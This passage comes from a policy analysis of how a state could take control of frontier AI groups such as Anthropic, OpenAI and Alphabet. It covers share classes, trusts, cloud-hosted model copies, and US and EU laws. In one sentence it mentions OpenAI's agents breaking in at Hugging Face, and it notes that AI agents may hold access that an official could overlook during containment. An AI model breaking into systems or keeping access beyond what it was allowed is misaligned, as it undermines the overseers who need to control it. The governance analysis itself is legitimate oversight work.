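Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, shareholders in general no longer hold Fried and Reiter's "kill switch". Amazon and Google have no votes, and outside investors cannot reach even a simple majority of the general vote without the founders. A state that bought shares would have the same problem.

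### Entering at the Trust

The Trust is the obvious place to start, because it elects most of the board. A government could persuade the trustees to appoint its nominees and step down, or obtain an order letting an official vote the T share, as a German agency votes the shares in Rosneft's subsidiaries. Because there is only one T share, the official could presumably replace directors by signing a document, without waiting for a meeting of the other shareholders.

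This may not give the state immediate control of the board, because the official needs four of the seven seats and can fill only three at first. The fourth is the designated director's, and if the nominating committee objects to the official's choice, the employees have to vote on it. Until they do, the state's three directors face the three whom the founders elect, plus the existing designated director. If the designated seat were vacant, the board would split three to three. Under the charter in force before the offering, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties.

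Removing the designated director for misconduct would not solve the problem, because the official would presumably need evidence of misconduct and the committee could still put the replacement's appointment to an employee vote. The official may find it easier to win over the committee or the staff. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees had no formal say in their board's decision and had to threaten to leave. Anthropic's employees might be able to keep a government from gaining a majority without anyone resigning.

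If the official did get four seats, the new majority could dismiss the chief executive and instruct the managers. The founders could not use the F share to remove these directors, because it carries no vote on the Trust's seats. But on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

Under the 2023 terms, the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can also go to court to enforce the Trust's purpose, which is to see that Anthropic balances profit with developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trustee who simply carried out a ministry's instructions would be easy to challenge. Anthropic has also planned for the T share passing to someone with no duty to its mission. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. As at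 OpenAI, this would make an order to withdraw a dangerous model easier to defend than an order to put one to military use.

### Entering at the founders' company

Despite its 50.1%, Founder LLC would not give a state a board majority while the Trust's four directors stay, because the F share can fill only three of the seven seats. This route may also be slow, because the F share votes alongside the Class A shares. That could mean calling a shareholders' meeting, for which Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice.

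The F share is more useful for blocking. An official who controlled it could defeat any merger or other proposal that needed the general vote, and could stop the founders from using it to help overrule the Trust. A government that took control of both the Trust and Founder LLC could eventually elect every director, and six of the seven appointments would not depend on the designated seat. Two orders would give it a secure majority, which either order alone might not. This would be multiple point of entry, but it would not split the group, because the Trust and Founder LLC both sit above the same company.

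The order would need careful drafting, because the F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. A government would lose the votes about three months after it expelled the founders or bought them all out, or after five of them left in protest. If the order only suspended the founders' rights, there might be no majority among them, and the votes would then follow the Class A shares. The safest order would leave the founders as members and let an official cast their votes.

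If the F share were lost, the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms. A new owner of most of the Class A shares could then fill only the seats outside the Trust's control, and only over successive elections. The T share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone.

### Entering at Anthropic PBC

Anthropic PBC, the public benefit corporation that issued all these shares, has no parent company. It appears to do much of the group's work itself. For example, it signed the main financing agreement with the chipmaker Broadcom, while a subsidiary leases the chips. At OpenAI, by contrast, several companies sit between the Foundation and the engineers.

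A compulsory order that put an official in charge of Anthropic PBC would displace the board faster than any change of shareholders. The official would take over the directors' powers in one step, without needing a majority of board seats or consulting the employees, and could direct the subsidiaries because Anthropic PBC owns them. This single-point-of-entry approach would need a law that allowed it, whereas an agreement with the trustees might not.

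The Trust and the founders could try to reverse the takeover. If they kept their votes, they could elect new directors the next day, leaving staff with two groups claiming to run the company. The order would therefore have to suspend the T and F shares while it was in force.

| Entry at | Effect on the board | What others could do next |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust | Three new directors at once, and a fourth if the committee or the employees agree | The founders and employees could try to overrule the Trust, and the company could sue the trustees |
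| Founder LLC | Up to three new directors, possibly after a shareholders' meeting | The Trust's four directors could outvote them |
| The Trust and Founder LLC | A majority that does not depend on the designated seat | The employees could object to one director, and shareholders could sue |
| Anthropic PBC | The official replaces the whole board | The Trust and the founders could elect a rival board unless the order suspended their votes |

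Public shareholders could not reverse any of these entries by voting, but they could claim compensation. About a week before the share offering, Anthropic proposed a price range that valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Because the T and F shares carry no claim on profits, nearly all of any compensation would presumably go to Class A and Class N holders, including Amazon and Google.

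The engineers would still have to cooperate. Employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor, but this is a weak reason to stay because the shares carry only voting rights. Some may also be wary of working under government officials after Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

### What Amazon, Google and the chip suppliers have at stake

Amazon has agreed to own no more than 12% of Anthropic. Google owned about 14% in early 2025, according to court documents that *The New York Times* obtained. That figure is only a rough guide to Google's present stake, because both companies have since agreed to invest more and Anthropic has sold shares to many others. Parekh reports that companies in the chip supply chain planned to buy $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering.

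These investments are closely tied to the supply of chips. Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on Anthropic meeting revenue targets, and the amount of computing capacity affects some of Amazon's funding. Broadcom has committed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, in place of cash rent for its chips, so it lends to Anthropic as well as leasing it chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". An official in charge of Anthropic would want to know whether a government takeover counted as a breach. Many terms are blacked out in the published contracts, but the official could read the originals.

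Estimates of Anthropic's total computing commitments vary:

- $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, from the October filing, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*.
- Roughly $800 billion in total, also from the October filing, according to Mowshowitz.
- $895.4 billion in total, from an amended filing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

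The lowest figure probably leaves out commitments that are not leases. The highest is more than 13 times Anthropic's annualized revenue, based on the $17 billion it took in during the third quarter. Rijo puts the contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $269 billion. If the totals are comparable, well over half of the commitments are to other suppliers.

A state that entered Anthropic PBC would take over these obligations as well as the models. It would not run out of money as quickly as at OpenAI, because Anthropic had about $131 billion available even before the share offering. That should cover salaries and computing for some time, but it is a small part of what the company has promised to pay in the coming years.

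### Who has copies of Claude?

Anthropic sells Claude through its own apps and developer interface, and through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Customers may get much the same answers from all of them, but different companies may be operating the model.

Of Anthropic's cloud investors, Amazon most clearly runs its own copy of Anthropic's models. According to Amazon's 2025 documentation for Bedrock, a developer delivers a model to Amazon, which then copies the software into accounts that Amazon's staff own and operate and the developer cannot access. This protects customers because Anthropic cannot read what they type, but it also means that Anthropic's engineers could not log in and switch off Amazon's copy.

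When Microsoft started offering Claude through Foundry in November 2025, the model ran on Anthropic's infrastructure and Microsoft handled access and billing, according to Anthropic's documentation at the time. Under that arrangement, a state could end the service by giving orders to Anthropic's engineers, without Microsoft's help. The companies may have changed the arrangement since then, so an official should check the current terms before relying on it.

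Google offers Claude as a managed service, which customers use through Google's interface. This suggests that there is a copy of Claude's weights on Google's machines, but it does not show which company's staff can open or move it. Anthropic could, for example, encrypt the weights and keep the key, so that Google could not read its copy.

| Where customers use Claude | Who seems to operate the model | What an official in charge of Anthropic could use |
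|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own apps and developer interface | Anthropic, often on rented machines | Direct instructions to the engineers |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon, on its 2025 description | The contract with Amazon |
| Google Cloud | Probably Google | The contract, and any access that Anthropic's engineers have |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, on the terms at launch | Direct instructions, if those terms still apply |

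Even where Anthropic operates the model, it often does so in a data center it doesn't own. The owner can cut the power, which would help a government that wants to shut Claude down but not one that wants to run it.

### Do Amazon or Google control Anthropic?

Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, supply it with chips and sell its products, but their Class N shares give them no votes on general matters and no power to elect directors. A state that took over Alphabet would therefore acquire Google's stake in Anthropic but no say in who ran Anthropic. If Amazon or Google sold its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares would generally convert to Class A shares, which have votes, but the founders could still outvote the buyer.

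Amazon and Google have more power as suppliers. If either withdrew its chips, Anthropic might have to delay a training run or turn customers away. The threat could make Anthropic's managers listen, particularly when chips are scarce. Google's revenue targets may also push Anthropic to sell more, whatever its Trust would prefer. But each supplier has a contract to honour and would damage its own investment by withdrawing. Anthropic also buys from several rivals, so losing one would hurt it but not necessarily stop it.

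A supplier's power is also mostly the power to withhold service. Amazon might be able to stop Anthropic from training a model on its chips, but it could not order Anthropic to train a different one, change Claude's behaviour or dismiss Dario Amodei. A government would therefore gain little by taking control of Amazon if it wanted to direct Anthropic's research. To interrupt that research, it might get further by approaching all the main suppliers than by working through Anthropic's share structure.

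If Amazon's Bedrock accounts work as it described them in 2025, its copies of Claude let it keep the model running for a time even if Anthropic's engineers walk out. Having the copies does not give Amazon the right to run Claude after the contract ends, or the training code and staff it would need to build the next Claude. Microsoft is in a stronger position at OpenAI because it has a long licence to the models.

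Amazon and Google are therefore influential suppliers, and at least one of them probably holds working copies, but neither controls Anthropic the way a parent company controls a subsidiary. Amazon also reportedly warned officials about Fable 5, a different kind of influence that worked through the government and required neither votes nor a contract.

### Which steps need an order to a cloud company?

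Without any separate order, an official in charge of Anthropic could stop new releases, close Anthropic's own apps, cancel engineers' passwords and end training runs on rented machines, if the engineers obeyed. The cloud companies would only have to keep following their customer's instructions.

| What the state wants | Is entry at Anthropic enough? | Order to a cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | Yes, if Anthropic's staff cooperate | Useful as a backup, to cut the power |
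| Withdraw Claude from Anthropic's own apps | Yes | Not needed |
| Withdraw Claude from Bedrock | Only if the contract lets Anthropic require it | Otherwise needed, to Amazon |
| Withdraw Claude from Google Cloud | Only if the contract or Anthropic's own access allows it | Otherwise needed, to Google |
| Destroy every copy and confirm it | No, unless Anthropic may inspect the cloud companies' machines | Needed, to every company that stores one |
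| Keep Claude running | Yes, while suppliers keep to their contracts | Needed if a supplier tries to leave |

The contracts may give Anthropic a right to suspend a model for safety reasons, and if they do, the official should invoke it immediately. But a government that feared a model would not want to wait while lawyers argued over whether the right existed. It would do better to prepare short orders to Amazon, Google and Microsoft beforehand and send them at the same time as it entered Anthropic PBC. The orders would not require the state to take over a cloud company. Each could name the model and tell the company to switch off its copies, preserve them for inspection or keep supplying computers.

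Timing matters less if the state only wants to keep Claude in service. It could leave the cloud companies alone until one of them threatened to withdraw. They would have good reasons to stay, since Anthropic is one of their largest customers and they own part of it.

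## Which company in a group do current laws and proposals reach?

An official would need legal authority to take charge of Anthropic PBC or to order Amazon to switch off its copy of Claude. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws about advanced AI models, and the United States has older laws that let the president direct industry in an emergency. Each law applies to a particular legal person, and only some take account of its parent or sister companies. Most let an authority require or forbid actions, but very few let it take control of a company.

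### California and New York

California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier models, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those whose gross revenues, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through other companies.

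In the Tarn example, Tarn Labs trains the model but may earn nothing from customers. The revenue of Tarn Holdings and Tarn Ireland would still count towards the $500 million, so the group could not avoid the law by keeping its sales in another company. Once Labs qualifies, it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Other companies in the group, including Holdings, have these duties only if they are developers themselves.

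It might be one, because the definition also covers a person who "initiated" the training. At Google, this could include both the company that ordered a training run and the company whose engineers carried it out. Affiliate status depends on control, so Microsoft is presumably not an affiliate of OpenAI despite its 27% stake, and Amazon and Google are presumably not affiliates of Anthropic, where their stakes are non-voting.

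California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. The law does not let the state block a release, appoint a manager or take possession of a model. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. In a takeover, the law would mainly help the state get information. Employees who manage safety risks may report serious dangers to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the law bars the developer from punishing them for doing so. The incident reports are less likely to help, because the definition of an incident is narrow. For example, stolen weights count only if someone is hurt, and OpenAI may not have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

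Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, according to the law-firm briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines an affiliate and a large frontier developer as SB 53 does, but it goes further in two ways that matter for corporate groups.

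The Act defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so New York could argue that several Google companies that built a model together are one developer, even if none of them did enough to qualify alone. The definition covers only non-governmental bodies. If the state turned a lab into a public agency, as Schneier and Sanders propose, the agency would probably fall outside the Act.

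New York also requires large developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their owners. A private developer must list everyone with an interest of 5% or more, now or in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it need only list owners of at least 50%. OpenAI would therefore have to name the Foundation and Microsoft, while Anthropic, which went public in November, might have nobody to name. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, which could show which legal entity at Google or OpenAI considers itself the developer. Developers need not disclose which company stores the weights, but they must renew the statement whenever ownership of a frontier model changes.

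A large developer may not develop or run a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The specific penalty for failing to file one is $1,000 a day, although the rule is worded like a licence requirement. Other violations carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will enforce the Act. In March 2023 the department took possession of Signature Bank, which was failing, and handed it to the FDIC the same day. The new office will have no comparable power over an AI developer.

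### The EU's "provider"

The EU's AI Act addresses the provider of a general-purpose AI model. According to a website of the Bundesnetzagentur, a German agency, a provider is a person or public body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark.

A company can therefore be the provider without employing any researchers. DeepMind Technologies sells its research to the rest of Alphabet, while Google LLC owns the Google DeepMind trademark, so Google LLC is more likely to be the provider of Gemini. Another Google company could be the provider instead if it offers the model in Europe. The European Commission's *General FAQ* refers to guidelines with examples for joint development and work by third parties. It also confirms that the rules cover companies outside the EU that place models on the EU market, including through a cloud service.

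The definition of a provider does not mention parents or affiliates, so a parent is a provider only if it meets the definition on its own. Public authorities are mentioned, so if the US government took over a lab and kept offering the lab's models in Europe under the government's name, it could become the provider and owe the Commission the same duties as a private company, though it would no doubt claim immunity as a foreign state.

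The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Under *Article 93*, it may ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of the provider's global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the provider were a small subsidiary, its lawyers would presumably argue that the 3% applied to the subsidiary's turnover, not the whole group's.

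The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission can use these powers. To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and can require the provider to turn off logs that would track the Commission's inspectors. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there is a risk of serious harm and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

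These are strong powers, but the Commission exercises them through the provider, which may not control every copy of its model. If the Commission demanded access to the machines that run Claude on Bedrock, for example, Anthropic might have to ask Amazon to grant it. A recall would have the same problem. It would also cover only the European market, so Anthropic could keep using the model in the United States. These provisions do not let the Commission replace a provider's directors or run its business.

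### Should the law regulate the developer or the model?

California decides whom to regulate partly by how much computing power went into a model. Writing before the state passed SB 53, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should start from the company instead.

They consider computing power a poor guide to danger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that did better on hard problems when it had more time to work on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding, although its training had almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations. It is also hard to agree on what to count. Regulators would have to decide, for instance, whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data.

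Some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign spy steal a training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish an internal safety check. Two models that are fairly safe alone might also be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if something goes wrong inside the firm. They contrast these products with medicines, which rarely become more dangerous after leaving the factory.

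They also reject rules based mainly on how people use AI. A model that deceives its users acquired that tendency in training, and the users can do little about it. They think such rules can also burden ordinary businesses, and that a bill Texas considered in 2025, for example, could have required a small firm to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

Their sample definition would cover any individual or entity that spends more than $1 billion a year on research to develop advanced general-purpose AI. The obvious objection is that a developer could split its spending among several companies so that none of them passed $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with this kind of evasion, and they mention four legal tools:

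- Veil piercing lets a court hold an owner responsible for a company's debts, usually because the owner abused the separation between them.
- Substantive consolidation lets a bankruptcy court pool the property and debts of several companies.
- The integrated enterprise test lets a court treat closely connected companies as a single employer.
- Common control tests in banking regulation look at whether one company has power over another, whatever their formal separation.

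They add that so few companies are at the frontier that any attempt to cheat would be obvious. This argument is persuasive for a group that reorganises to escape a rule, but AI groups usually have several companies for other reasons. DeepMind Technologies spent roughly $1.3 billion in 2024 on staff employed by other Alphabet companies, so under the sample definition it might count as a frontier developer with no employees. The companies that employ the staff and pay for the research might count as well. Veil piercing would be of little use because nobody would be evading a rule. A common control test would work better. SB 53 uses one to define an affiliate, but applies it only to revenue.

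Even a good test of this kind would only help a regulator decide which companies to treat together. It would not give officials the power to instruct those companies' engineers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that it would. Their paper is about whom to regulate. They leave open what the rules should require, and the possibilities they describe range from publishing safety information to oversight as strict as that of nuclear power plants.

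They take more seriously the objection that rules for the largest companies will miss most of the risk if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers. They accept this and say that society would still need special rules for the frontier, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. The same problem would limit a takeover, because control of OpenAI would not help a government stop an equally dangerous model that a small company had published.

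### The Defense Production Act

The US Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 and renews most of it for a few years at a time. The Act lets the president require a person to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. "Person" covers companies and other organised groups, so an order could go to Anthropic PBC, Google LLC or a cloud firm.

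An order of this kind does not bind the recipient's parent merely because the parent owns the recipient. But the Act's regulations require the recipient to pass the priority on to suppliers whose goods or services it needs. An order to Anthropic could therefore reach data centres at Amazon and Google that the state could not reach by taking control of Anthropic's shares, although only to keep Anthropic supplied.

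The government's power to order a company to make something new is much less certain. The regulations normally let a company refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply. An order to supply the army with the existing Claude before other customers fits the Act fairly well, but if the army wants a Claude trained without certain refusals, Anthropic could say that no such product exists. A wilful violation of the Act's priority rules is a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, but a prosecution would not give the army the model.

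The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. The president can still use another part of the Act to force a foreign owner to sell an American business. This power would not apply to OpenAI, Alphabet or Anthropic while Americans control them, and it would not make the state the new owner.

### Truman and the steel mills

The main limit on a president who wants to seize a company dates from the Korean War. In April 1952 the steelworkers' union was about to strike, and President Harry Truman feared the army would run short of weapons. He ordered Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to take possession of the plants and other property of a list of steel companies. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills, now on behalf of the United States. This was a form of multiple point of entry, because the order applied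 to each company's property and let the shareholders keep their shares.

The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered seizure as a way to settle labour disputes and had decided against it. Two laws, one of them the Defense Production Act, did allow the government to take property under certain conditions, but Truman had not used them. His lawyers considered the Act's procedure too slow for the crisis.

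Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote the opinion that lawyers now cite most. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorised an action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when the president acted against Congress's wishes. A president who took over an AI developer by decree would want to show that some law permitted it. If no law did, the developer's lawyers could point out that Congress had let the requisition power lapse.

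*Youngstown* limits what the president can do alone. Congress could still authorize a takeover of AI developers by law, although the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay just compensation for property it took.

Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, a conscription law that is still in force, comes closer to a seizure power than the Defense Production Act does. It lets the president place compulsory orders for articles or materials that the armed forces need. If a company refuses, the president may take immediate possession of its plant, mine or other facility and have a government agency operate it. The company is entitled to fair compensation.

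Congress wrote section 18 in 1948 with factories in mind. A court would have to decide whether a model is an "article" and whether a data centre is a facility that produces it. The president could take possession only of facilities belonging to the company that refused an order, so an official could have legal possession of Anthropic's offices while Amazon still had the machines.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

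The government came close to using the Defense Production Act against an AI developer in February 2026. Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and its terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, wanted Anthropic to allow every lawful use. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until that Friday to agree. Otherwise, the Pentagon might invoke the Act to compel Anthropic's cooperation or declare the company a supply chain risk.

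Amodei refused, pointing out that the threats contradicted each other because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated Anthropic as a danger to it. That Friday, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation over the Defense Production Act, so no court had to decide whether the government can use the Act to change the terms on which a company supplies a model.

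Congress created the supply-chain powers to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of sensitive government systems. They let officials exclude a company's products from certain government purchases, but not obtain the products, replace the company's managers or vote its shares. The designation was almost the opposite of a takeover, because it cut the government off from the model for which it had wanted better terms.

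Hegseth's announcement went much further than these powers. He said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. On a literal reading, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all work for the military, would have had to choose between their defence contracts and Anthropic. The government could then have stopped a large part of Anthropic's work without taking control of any company in the group.

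The formal letter that Anthropic received in early March was narrower. Anthropic understood it to cover only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Microsoft, Google and Amazon said they would keep offering Claude to customers for work unrelated to defence. The designation named Anthropic, but it also restricted what the cloud companies could supply to the Pentagon. They kept their stakes, their contracts and any copies of Claude they had.

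Anthropic PBC sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which would violate the First Amendment. She temporarily blocked Trump's instruction to the agencies and the designation under one of the statutes. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case, and it heard arguments in May. The two rulings left Anthropic able to work with civilian agencies but excluded from Pentagon contracts.

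The dispute is a limited test of a takeover because the government never tried to control the company, but it gives some idea of how one might begin. The Pentagon dealt with Anthropic PBC and did not try to act through the Trust, the founders' company or the cloud investors. Anthropic went to court within days of the formal letter and won a partial victory in under three weeks. A court could act at least as fast against an official who had just replaced Anthropic's board, and the company's employees would be waiting to see whom to obey.

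### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* asked Congress for a national law that would build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois and override state laws on the same risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline.

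The blueprint places duties on "companies" and "large frontier developers" but says little about how they fit into a group. Khan (2026), in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that Congress might cancel the state laws years before CAISI was ready to replace them. SB 53's affiliate test could disappear with those laws unless Congress copied it. OpenAI also wants the government to have enough computing capacity to run frontier models when national security requires it. That capacity is one of the things a state needs to operate a model, and having it would make the state less dependent on a cloud firm's cooperation.

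Anthropic's framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, called for a stronger regulator. As Khan describes it, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went further, outlining a law that would also let officials block a risky training run and require frontier labs to admit outside evaluators. The power over training would cover the period before release, where the authority of OpenAI's own safety committee is unclear, but it would still only let officials forbid a run. Because a "lab" is not a legal person, a bill based on the plan would have to specify which company at Google may not start the run.

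The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, according to the magazine *Reason*. A ban on an activity can apply to whichever company carries it out, so a group could not avoid it by moving the work to a sister company in the same country. But the authorities would have to identify the responsible company before prosecuting it, and a ban does not by itself put anybody in charge of a model that already exists.

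Only the proposals for public ownership would give the government shares. Sanders's wealth fund bill could give it considerable control of an ordinary company. But the bill would take stock from each class in proportion, which would be awkward at Anthropic, where the T and F classes have only one share each. If Anthropic had to create a second T share for the government, the government and the Trust might deadlock over most of the board. If the bill left those two classes alone, the government would have as little control as any other buyer of Anthropic's ordinary shares. The Foundation's Class N stock at OpenAI raises the same problem.

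### Does any law treat an AI group like a failing bank?

Neither American law nor the EU's AI Act lets an authority take over an AI group the way the FDIC can take over failing banks and their parents. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act applies only to financial companies, so the FDIC could not use it on OpenAI even if OpenAI collapsed.

| Law | Legal person it addresses | Parents and affiliates | What an authority can do |
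|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The developer that trained the model or initiated its training | Their revenue counts, but they have no duties | Sue for penalties |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same, or a group acting in concert | Their revenue counts, and the developer must name large owners | Sue for penalties and fine those who don't file |
| AI Act (EU) | The provider | Only if they are providers themselves | Inspect the model, keep it off the EU market and fine the provider |
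| Defense Production Act | Any person able to fill an order | By a separate order, or as suppliers | Demand priority supply |
| Supply-chain powers | The supplier that officials name | They keep control of the supplier | Exclude its products from certain government purchases |
| Military Selective Service Act, section 18 | A company that refuses a compulsory order | Their own facilities are outside its reach | Take possession of the company's facilities |
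| Dodd-Frank Act, Title II | A failing financial company | Subsidiaries, through the parent's shares | Take control of the company |

Section 18 is the only law in the table that could put officials in charge of an AI developer's property, and it lacks most of what makes bank resolution work. It does not transfer shareholders' votes or create a bridge company. It does not require suppliers to wait before cancelling their contracts, and it provides no credit line for salaries and computing. A government that used it would have to solve these problems after taking possession, while the company challenged the seizure in court.

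Other countries have laws for controlling companies that are not banks. Germany placed Rosneft's subsidiaries under trusteeship and the Netherlands issued an order at Nexperia, relying on laws about energy, foreign trade and essential goods. A government could try to stretch such a law to cover an AI developer, but it would have to argue, for instance, that a model is an essential good. That argument will become easier to make as hospitals and power companies come to depend on AI.

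Another precedent is American nuclear law, which Ball and Ramakrishnan mention as a model for the strictest kind of oversight. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke a plant's licence and take back its nuclear fuel. In cases of extreme importance to national defence or public safety, it can enter and operate the plant without first going through the usual procedures, but must pay for its use. These powers apply to the plant and the fuel, so the Commission doesn't need to work out which company in the group controls the others. A similar law for AI would have to cover every data centre that held a copy of the model, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

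## Which strategy suits which AI group?

To compare the two strategies, assume Congress has passed a law that lets an official enter any American company in an AI group, suspend shareholders' votes and send binding orders to companies outside the group. The official still has to decide which companies to enter.

The Financial Stability Board's preconditions for banks are a reasonable starting point. No regulator has adapted them for AI developers, so the adaptation here and the comparison based on it are inferences from bank practice and from what the three groups have disclosed.

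### Which bank preconditions carry over?

The Financial Stability Board favours single entry for a bank that manages its money and risk centrally. Integration matters for an AI group too, but it depends more on who gives instructions than on who manages the money. An AI group is integrated in this sense if one set of managers directs the people who train, store and serve the model, whichever company employs them, as is clearly the case at Alphabet.

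Companies in a banking group mostly provide shared services to each other, but OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their most important service, computing, from outside their groups. The Board wants contracts with outside suppliers to remain enforceable during a resolution in every relevant country. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a cloud company from ending its contract merely because the state had taken over its customer. A government would also want a clause that banks don't need, letting the developer make the cloud company list its copies of a model and switch them off.

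Separability matters for AI groups as well as banks. OpenAI and Anthropic do little except AI, so the state could run either without first separating it from a larger group. Google DeepMind would be much harder to separate, since the company with that name has no employees. The rest of the group must also be able to operate without the lab, and Google Search now relies on Gemini to write answers.

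A state taking control of an AI group would need foreign authorities' consent almost as much as one taking control of a bank. Foreign bank regulators worry about losing local funds, while a government whose hospitals use Claude might worry that it would lose the service or that American officials would read what its doctors type. The Bank of England's *Planning to fail* says that national solutions alone cannot deal with such cross-border issues. The Board wants senior officials from the main countries involved to review a bank's plans at least once a year. Governments do not appear to have any such arrangement for an AI developer.

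Loss-absorbing capacity at the parent has no counterpart while the developer is solvent. A dangerous model doesn't create a financial shortfall, and writing off Alphabet's bonds would not disable any copy of Gemini. If a developer went bankrupt, the parent's bonds would matter again, but perhaps less than at a bank. Anthropic's largest known commitments, for example, are promises to pay for computing, and a receiver who cancelled them would have nowhere to run the model. The state would still need ready cash to pay the engineers and the data centres from the first day.

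The Board also expects a bank to produce information about each of its legal entities on request. An AI developer would need a list of every copy of the weights and of everyone who can move one. That list may have to include AI agents, because an official who cancelled every employee's password might overlook an agent that has its own. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which examines the access that developers give to AI agents, argues that governments lack the information they need to write emergency plans and containment protocols.

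### Three places to enter, five criteria

The official could enter at the top of the group, at the lab's own company, or at several companies in a coordinated way. These options look different in each group:

- At OpenAI, the top is the Foundation. The lab's own company is probably OpCo. Coordinated entry would cover OpenAI Group, OpCo and any sister company that has a copy of the model or employs its engineers.
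- At Alphabet, the top is Alphabet Inc. Google LLC is the nearest thing to a lab company. Coordinated entry would cover both, with Britain separately entering the company that employs the London researchers.
- At Anthropic, the top company and the lab's company are both Anthropic PBC. Coordinated entry would add the Trust and Founder LLC, whose votes choose its board.

The table lists the best option on each criterion. It leaves out orders to cloud companies and other outsiders, because a state could issue them alongside any option.

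| Criterion | OpenAI | Alphabet | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach over the model | Several companies, because outsiders don't know which one has the weights | The top, because its managers already direct staff across the subsidiaries | Anthropic PBC, because it does much of the work and owns the subsidiaries |
| Speed | OpCo, if it is the right company, because the official could instruct engineers on the first day | Alphabet and Google LLC together, because officials could instruct Google's managers directly | Anthropic PBC, because no shareholder or employee has to vote |
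| Business taken over without need | OpCo, by a small margin, because the charity's other work stays out of it | No good option, because even Google LLC brings Search, YouTube and Android | No real difference, because the group does little except AI |
| Exposure to foreign refusal | No real difference, because the known companies are American and any copies abroad stay abroad | Several companies, if Britain agrees, because a British order would bind the London staff directly | No real difference, because a foreign government could obstruct any of the options |
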